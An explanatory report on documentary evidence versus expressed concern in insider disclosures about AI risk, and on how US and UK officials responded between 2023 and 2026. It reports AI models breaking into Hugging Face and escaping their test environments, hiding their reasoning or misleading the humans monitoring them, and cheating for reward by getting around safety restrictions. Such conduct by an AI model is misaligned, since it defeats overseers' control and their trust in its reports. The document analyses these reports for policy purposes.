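# Documentary evidence and expressed concern in disclosures about AI risk

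## What counts as documentary evidence, and what counts as expressed concern?

People who build artificial intelligence have warned governments about it for several years, some while still in their jobs and some as they left. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Other insiders have given numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophe, resigned in public, or passed documents to reporters. The companies have published test results and accounts of their own accidents.

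Documentary evidence is a record that someone made in the course of work and that others can check, such as a test result, an internal message or an incident log. Expressed concern is a person's stated belief or fear about AI risk, offered without records that would let others check it. Between 2023 and 2026, officials did not always respond more strongly to documentary evidence than to expressed concern. When a researcher resigned in September 2026 without attaching any documents, US senators of opposite politics commented within a day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Some detailed records, by contrast, have led to no binding action.

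Two companies and three testing bodies recur in this history. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models. Its rival Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It refuses money from AI companies but uses free model access that they provide. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests the most capable models, partners with METR and funds it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

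That last body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced its conversion into CAISI (NIST, 2025). By 30 September 2026, a NIST page was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NIST, 2026).

### A belief and a record

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, known as alignment science. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times Australia, quotes the post. It counts as expressed concern, in the form of a personal probability estimate. An outsider can confirm that Hubinger wrote it, but it contains nothing an official could use to check whether 10% is too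 high or too low.

News reports can also attribute such a figure to the wrong source. The summary box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the estimate to Anthropic, while the article correctly gives it as Hubinger's own. A reader who read only the box would think that a company had estimated the risk of extinction.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and declined to release to the public, offers an example of documentary evidence. When OpenAI did something similar in February 2019 with a much weaker model, GPT-2, much of the industry was dismissive. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* identifies the evidence as the difference, since this time there were thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in operating systems and browsers. A browser's maker can check a reported flaw by repeating the attack,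 without having to trust Anthropic. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, also told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). That larger number is a company employee's description until someone outside Anthropic can count the vulnerabilities.

Whether a disclosure counts as documentary evidence or expressed concern does not depend on its accuracy or on the sincerity or rank of the person making it, since a frightened engineer may be right and a test result may be wrong. The term "whistleblower" does not help much either. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejects the term for himself because he gave away no company secrets and only said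 in public what AI researchers discuss privately. By his own account, then, he disclosed what he believed.

### What each record can prove

An evaluation result is the outcome of a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure ability, testers might, for example, tell the model to break into a server and see whether it succeeds. To measure tendency, they might give it an ordinary task and see whether it breaks in anyway. Success on an ability test proves that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions, but failure proves less because a better prompt or better tools might have produced a success.

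Models can also cheat. The US centre's research blog, which is on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, has an article about cheating in tests of agents.

An evaluation is easier for others to check when they have access to the model. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST's news list. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough hardware can run a comparable test. With an unreleased model, outsiders depend on the developer to give them access or report its results honestly. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

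To establish how a company's managers interpreted an evaluation result, an official needs an internal document as well as the result itself. Internal documents are memos, emails, policies and chat messages that staff wrote for the company's own use. Suppose an engineer emails her manager that a model is unsafe to release. The email is good evidence that the manager received a warning on a certain date, and any reply is good evidence of what he decided. But the email gives only the engineer's opinion on whether the model was unsafe, so it counts as documentary evidence of the warning and as expressed concern about the model's safety. This matters a great deal in law, where a company's liability often depends on what it knew and when.

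An incident log is a dated record of what an AI system did in a particular event and, if recorded, how the company handled it. It can prove that something happened, whereas a test can prove only that it could. The leading example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes those models as operating under reduced safeguards, so a log of what they did does not show that the version on sale would do the same.

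A log is also a poor guide to causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst of them for the "motives" behind the behaviour and the training that produced those motives. METR thinks independent researchers should ideally conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

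### Cases in between

Many disclosures fall between stating a belief and producing a document. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations for the humans monitoring them. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* retells the story. The sources were describing tests, which leave records, but the public has only the descriptions. These accounts are strong evidence of alarm inside the companies and much weaker evidence of what any one model did in any one test.

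The same goes for the five unnamed people in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, who told reporters that staff had taken complaints about weak security to OpenAI's leaders and board. If some of those complaints were emailed, the emails are internal documents, but the people's recollections are not. Accounts of this kind belong with expressed concern, but unlike a probability estimate, they help an official know what to ask for.

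When a newspaper has read internal messages and paraphrases them without printing them, its report provides somewhat more evidence, because someone outside the company has confirmed that the messages exist and has risked their reputation by saying so. Readers still see only what the reporter chose to include, and an official who wants to rely on the exact wording must obtain the originals. It seems fair to class such messages as documentary evidence, but to give them less weight than the originals would have.

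A company's report on itself calls for a different kind of caution, because the company chooses what to include. Yet in its 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies have little reason to invent their own failures, so admissions like this one are stronger evidence than the reassurances around them.

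On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a 91-page review of the same incident. Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, without payment from OpenAI, according to the review's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they flagged.

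But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. So the review is better evidence than the company's report of what the agents did that week, but it provides little evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand, for which the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

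Outside reviewers face limits on access elsewhere too. Anthropic has promised METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, except for model architectures, the internal designs of its models. METR said that in a separate pilot at OpenAI, the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports both limits. A review under such terms is documentary evidence of what the reviewers saw and could publish, and readers need to know the terms to weigh it.

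### How records reach officials

A government may get a company's records through a leak, voluntary publication or compulsion, and the route affects how complete the records are likely to be.

In a leak, an insider hands over material without the company's permission. The company can't edit the material first, but the insider chooses what to include, perhaps in a hurry or to make a case. US law protects such insiders unevenly. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and many AI risks are not illegal. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or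 national security, and Sayidali and colleagues favour it for that reason. The bill would require a reasonable belief rather than proof, so an employee could qualify without taking any documents. But because the danger must be "specific", an employee who can describe a particular test or event would qualify more easily than one who fears the technology in general.

When companies publish voluntarily, they choose what to disclose and when, but outsiders can still learn a good deal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily and that it had no plans to release. Companies can also share records with a government but not the public. The US centre runs its own evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers.

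Compelled production means that someone with legal power demands the records. In the United States, a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a regulator can make a formal demand in an investigation, and a court can order each side in a lawsuit to give records to the other. The official then chooses which records to seek, instead of the company or a leaker choosing which to release. But a demand has to describe what it seeks, and officials cannot easily describe a document they have never heard of. An anonymous tip to a newspaper may therefore be more useful as a guide for writing a subpoena than as evidence.

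### Six steps of official response

Whether a disclosure "moved" a government depends on what counts as movement. The six steps below run roughly from the least demanding response to the most demanding.

| Step | Officials have moved if... | It falls short if... |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public comment | an official responds in public to the particular disclosure | the official speaks about AI in general |
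| 2. Letter or hearing | legislators or an agency put written questions or demands to a company, or take testimony | someone merely calls for a hearing |
| 3. Formal investigation | a body that can compel records opens an inquiry into named conduct | staff ask for an informal briefing |
| 4. Executive action | a government or agency issues an order, or intervenes with a company over a specific model | a minister or president promises to act |
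| 5. Binding law | a legislature or regulator adopts duties that it can enforce | a bill is pending, or companies sign a voluntary pledge |
| 6. Halt to training or release | officials stop a training run or keep a model off the market | a company pauses of its own accord |

After the Axios report of November 2026, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. His statement is public comment, while a hearing with those employees would be the second step. Twenty House Democrats had already reached the second step in October, when they wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The pause does not count as a halt on this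 scale, because OpenAI imposed it and could lift it.

The fourth step covers acts that vary widely in force. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Earlier that month, the president had signed an order telling agencies to set up a voluntary testing protocol for new models. A subpoena in a formal investigation is one step lower but would bind a company more tightly than either, so a step's number is only a rough guide to its force.

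Since August 2026, the European Union (EU) has been able to order a model off its market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). A disclosure would reach the sixth step, at the top of the scale, only if the EU used this power partly because of the disclosure.

That last condition applies at every step and is the hardest to establish. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported that the Senate was investigating OpenAI. The article's summary points to the Hugging Face break-in as the cause, although the timing suggests the resignation. Detailed records of the break-in had been public since August. The best available guide to the cause is the reason officials give in a letter, an order or the text of a law, but a politician may cite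 a document for a decision that a frightening headline had already prompted.

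## Have personal estimates and resignations moved officials?

### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI systems possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about AI's dangers. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as high a priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Neither Hinton nor the statement's organisers attached any records to support their warnings.

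The British government responded almost at once. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said publicly that his government was looking carefully at the statement, and on 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. In a speech a week before the summit, he quoted the statement and announced the testing body now called the AI Security Institute. Officials rarely name a warning as a reason for what they do, so this is unusually good evidence that the statement had an effect. It was not the only influence on Sunak, whose government published its own study of the risks the week of the speech. Of these responses, founding the testing body came closest to executive action. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, but it was not binding.

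On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to tell the US government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. The order's link to the warnings is weaker than in Britain. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, as AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* recounts, so it lasted less than fifteen months.

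The 13 signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 made the narrower request that AI companies stop silencing critics and give employees an anonymous way to report risks. In July, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues sent Sam Altman written questions about safety and about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. That puts the response at the second step, a letter or hearing. But the senators may have written because of leaked exit agreements that had already embarrassed the company.

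Congress has done little with the idea since. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a committee in May 2025 and by late November 2026 had not had a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. California went further with SB 53, which requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. This is close to what the signatories wanted, and it is binding law, the fifth step, although Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was already working on AI safety legislation before the letter appeared.

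Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay in The New York Times objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. Neither produced records of a dangerous model or prompted a reaction in Congress like the one that came in September.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

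Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

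As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's argument was more careful than those phrases suggest. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making that decision alone.

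Coxon made a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, but he did not identify a dangerous model, describe a test or quote an internal message. Several colleagues confirmed the claim without being asked by a reporter. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a post agreeing with Coxon, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

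These replies confirm what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs. The beliefs could still be wrong, since colleagues who see the same results and talk to each other every day can share a mistake. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan would help an official more than his percentage, because a committee could ask Anthropic for whatever plan it has and judge the answer.

The resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). That figure needs some caution because the same article wrongly describes a Senate bill as already introduced, and because a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen.

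Doubts about Coxon surfaced quickly. Two days after he resigned, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, with a headline describing the story as now "a lot more complicated". A senior House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker did not question Coxon's sincerity. Solender also reports that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, which makes it harder to believe that he acted for money. But he could be sincere and still be wrong, and his four months at Anthropic were a short time to learn how the company handles risk.

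Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on how the government tests frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, describes a letter in which a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it had passed safeguards.

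Despite the attention, the officials' response was public comment, the lowest step on the scale. The House Democrats addressed their letter to the Speaker, not to an AI company, and Schumer sought his briefing from the administration. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI that week, but it was over the Hugging Face breach.

Congress noticed Coxon after paying little attention to earlier departures. The News International's explanation is that a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic backed him within hours, so lawmakers could not easily dismiss him as an activist or a man with a grudge. This is a better explanation than the one in the Standard's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity*, which attributes the new urgency to researchers having attached a date and a probability to their fears. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hinton had given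 both in December 2024, when he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years.

The summer's incidents probably mattered too. Lawmakers had known about the Hugging Face breach for weeks when Coxon resigned. Sharma resigned in February, before those incidents, and no colleague of Hubinger's rank confirmed his fears with a figure. The comparison suggests that a resignation alone is not enough to move officials, but it can't separate the effect of Hubinger's reply from the effect of the incidents. If the incidents made lawmakers more receptive, the reaction to Coxon was partly due to documentary evidence.

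### Can officials use a probability estimate?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that personal estimates of the risk should not sway officials. Insurers can work out a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a catalogue of orbits. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone have no past cases or comparable theory to draw on, so they rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number. They add that a democratic government owes its citizens reasons when it limits their freedom, and that a number reasonable people can reject is a poor reason.

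Forecasters reply that personal judgement has a track record. In tournaments run over many years, some people have consistently predicted one-off events such as elections and wars better than chance and better than most experts. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a record is little evidence of skill at judging very rare events.

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event's true chance is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster puts it at 1%. Over many such questions, her average score will be worse than that of someone who gives the true chance by (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. For comparison, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Exaggerating the danger a hundredfold barely worsens her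 score, so her good record on ordinary questions is no reason to trust her on extinction.

Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly changed either group's estimates. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had been resolved by then and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. It found little connection between a person's accuracy and their extinction estimate, so the scores did not show which group to believe.

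The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such numbers in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. He argued that people have to act on one-off events whether or not good statistics exist, and that someone who calls a disaster "unlikely" is making the same judgement as someone who says 5%, only less clearly. A number does not have to imply that its author has a lot of evidence. Defenders of expert judgement add that an official who does nothing is also relying on an estimate, namely that the risk is small enough to ignore.

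That last argument is sound, but it does not show that 10% is a better guess than 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor advised choosing policies that would be worth having across the whole range of estimates, and much of what Congress discussed in 2026 fits that advice. A duty to test models and report dangerous results is useful whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in ten. But the drawbacks of a ban on superintelligence would seem worth accepting only to someone who thinks the danger is considerable.

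Officials have made little use of the figure. After Hubinger's post, Gallego compared the AI companies to Dr Frankenstein reporting that the monster was escaping, and other lawmakers spoke of alarms and warning bells. They cited insiders' fear, and did not argue that a 10% risk was too high but a 1% risk would have been acceptable. They seem to have treated the estimate as a sign of how worried the experts were, so its accuracy hardly mattered for their purpose.

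### From momentum to stall in the Senate

Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The News International also names John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and credits the resignation with bringing the three together. But senators seldom negotiate a nearly finished bill in two days, so it is more likely that the talks were already under way and the resignation made them urgent.

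Cruz's involvement was a surprise, because he had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, an effort the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The bill would have required companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them. Senators also debated letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation known as a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

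Over the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. By Monday, however, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) was reporting that Congress had no consensus on what to do. It found that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks.

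Trump opposed any new limits. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he dismissed efforts to restrain the technology as a "conspiracy". Johnson said that a rushed emergency session would lose the race with China, and he preferred that Congress meet with the companies' chief executives. The schedule helped him, because the House had four working days left before the midterm elections of 3 November. By 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone.

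Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. The senators had not published a text or introduced a bill, so the talks did not get close to the fifth step.

On the same day, Trump hosted technology executives and signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal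 Control* (2026).

It was still a shift for a president who had said two weeks earlier that he was the only guardrail AI needed. The executives' public appeals are a plausible cause, since the leaders of three companies that signed had called for restraint. The summer's incidents are an equally plausible cause.

### The unnamed employees of November

More than two dozen people gave the most detailed collective warning so far in an Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and earns rewards for passing tests. As models improve, they also get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can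 include getting around safety restrictions.

Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

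Officials can follow up on Anthropic's reply, because a delay to a training run leaves a record of dates and decisions. The sources offered less to check, but their number adds some credibility. Two dozen people are less likely than one to be acting on a private grievance, although a reader can't tell how many of them had seen the tests and how many had heard about them from colleagues.

By the next day, three Democratic senators and Sanders, an independent who sits with them, had responded. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted Congress to act, and Sanders again demanded a pause. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collects these replies, which are all public comments. The four senators had no power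 to set the Senate's agenda until January, when Democrats would take control.

Some of the pressure may have been less visible. *Behind the Curtain*, a column published the same day, reports that Trump's top cybersecurity officials privately agreed that AI demanded fast action by both parties (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The columnists argue for acting on what insiders say, because a government that waits for an attack on the power grid will panic and make bad policy. The argument is persuasive where the harm would be irreversible. But it gives officials no way to decide which insiders to believe, and insiders disagree on whether to fix the models or stop training them.

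### Where legislation stood in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, none of these warnings had led to a federal law on AI safety, but the political situation had changed. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll cited there, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll didn't separate the two, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about extinction and how many about electricity bills.

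On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, who had promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within his first 100 days, as IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports. Van Hollen's plan included independent evaluations and clearer liability for risks from models that companies never release, where the Axios sources said the danger lay. Schumer's spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation, with work starting in January.

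Senators Mark Warner, Schatz and Andy Kim backed a proposal for a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. Representative Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety. Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

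The toughest bill was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Such an order would reach the top of the scale. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended on 3 January, but that the bill was still in committee. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the bill, which was introduced almost seven weeks earlier, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

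Trump's veto remained the largest obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Cruz was still interested and said he hoped the next Congress would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

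### Have statements achieved nothing?

According to The News International, Congress ignored every insider who spoke up before Coxon. There is some support for this. In 2023 Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard technology executives in private. The forums led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI, but did not lead to a safety law. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the closed doors. The Senate released no full record, so neither the press nor the public could examine the executives' claims or understand why anyone needed to act. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the format at the time, and Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, but testimony that is not recorded or published is still a weak basis for a law.

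The claim of "nothing" is too strong outside Congress, even if the extinction statement was only one cause among several. Sunak cited the statement when he announced a testing institute that still operates. Biden's order reached the fourth step in a year when officials had little more than warnings to go on.

Where statements do seem to have helped, the result was often a new way of collecting records. The British institute tests models. Biden's order made developers hand over their test results, and the duty of care that senators discussed in September would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of precautions. An official who takes a warning seriously but can't check it has good reason to ask for the means to do so. On this view, expressed concern and documentary evidence are more like two stages of the same process than rivals, and the problem in Washington has been that expressed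 concern so rarely led to the collection of evidence.

Repeated warnings can also tire officials. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers and White House advisers were saying they wished the industry's leaders would stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". A senator's letter to a company normally counts as the second step on the scale, but Moreno was objecting to the warnings themselves.

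The administration had a different complaint about Anthropic. Amodei had attended the White House gathering in late September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites, and Anthropic told officials about them only on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Officials were already tired of hearing about the end of the world, and they were angry that Anthropic had not told them about the websites sooner. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

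## Why would a document persuade an official when a warning does not?

An official usually can't check a researcher's claim that a model is dangerous, and she may suspect that he wants something from her, such as a ban or attention. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In their terms, a sender knows something, a receiver has to decide what to do, and the two may want different outcomes. Whether the receiver should believe the sender depends on whether he could lie and what he would lose by lying.

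### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a receiver can learn from such statements. In its model, the sender knows a number exactly but reports only the range it lies in when his interests differ somewhat from the receiver's.

Suppose the danger from a model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an official wants the strength of her response to match it. A researcher knows the true figure but wants a response 0.1 above it, perhaps because he cares more than she does about future generations. If she took his figure at face value, he would add 0.1 to the true one. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and soon she could learn nothing from his exact figures.

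The researcher can still be believed if he uses only two vague messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The official responds to each with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A researcher who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he has no preference between the messages. He does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so he tells the truth. But once the gap between the responses the two people want reaches 0.25, the official can learn nothing from him, even through vague messages.

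According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can tell a receiver everything he knows and she can believe him if they want exactly the same thing, but his message gives her no information if their interests are directly opposed.

On this account, an official who suspects some exaggeration should take "more than 10%" to mean "high" and disregard the number. That is roughly how lawmakers treated Hubinger's estimate in September 2026. The official should also ask what the speaker stands to gain. A researcher who criticises his own employer has less reason to exaggerate than an executive whose company might benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

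People seem to trust cheap talk more than the theory predicts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys laboratory games based on the model. In one well-known example, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) found that senders told more of the truth than the theory predicted and that receivers relied on them more. Students playing for small sums are very different from senators, but the result is a reason to doubt that officials ignore every warning they can't check.

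### Records that can be withheld but not faked

The opposite assumption is that a sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) argued that buyers will then expect any information a salesman withholds to be bad for his product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose ten AI companies have each run the same safety test, and each has a different score from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous). They can't fake a score, but they don't have to publish it. The company that scored 1 publishes. Officials now know that the silent companies have scores from 2 to 10, with an average of 6, so the companies that scored from 2 to 5 would rather publish than have officials assume a 6. The average among the silent companies is then worse, so the best of them publish too. This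 process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the company that scored 10 is silent, and officials can infer its score.

Officials can't reliably infer bad news from a company's silence when they don't know whether it has anything to hide. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken give the example of Alberto Gonzales, US attorney general under George W. Bush, whose motives as a witness were still unclear a decade later. People questioning a witness may be unsure both what the facts are and how much he knows, which makes his silence much weaker evidence.

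Suppose 50 of 100 companies have run a test, and the 25 that passed publish their results. Of the 75 silent companies, 50 never ran the test and 25 are hiding a failure, so an official who suspects a silent company of hiding a failure will be right only a third of the time. A law requiring companies to say which tests they have run would let the official infer far more from silence, even if companies could keep the results private.

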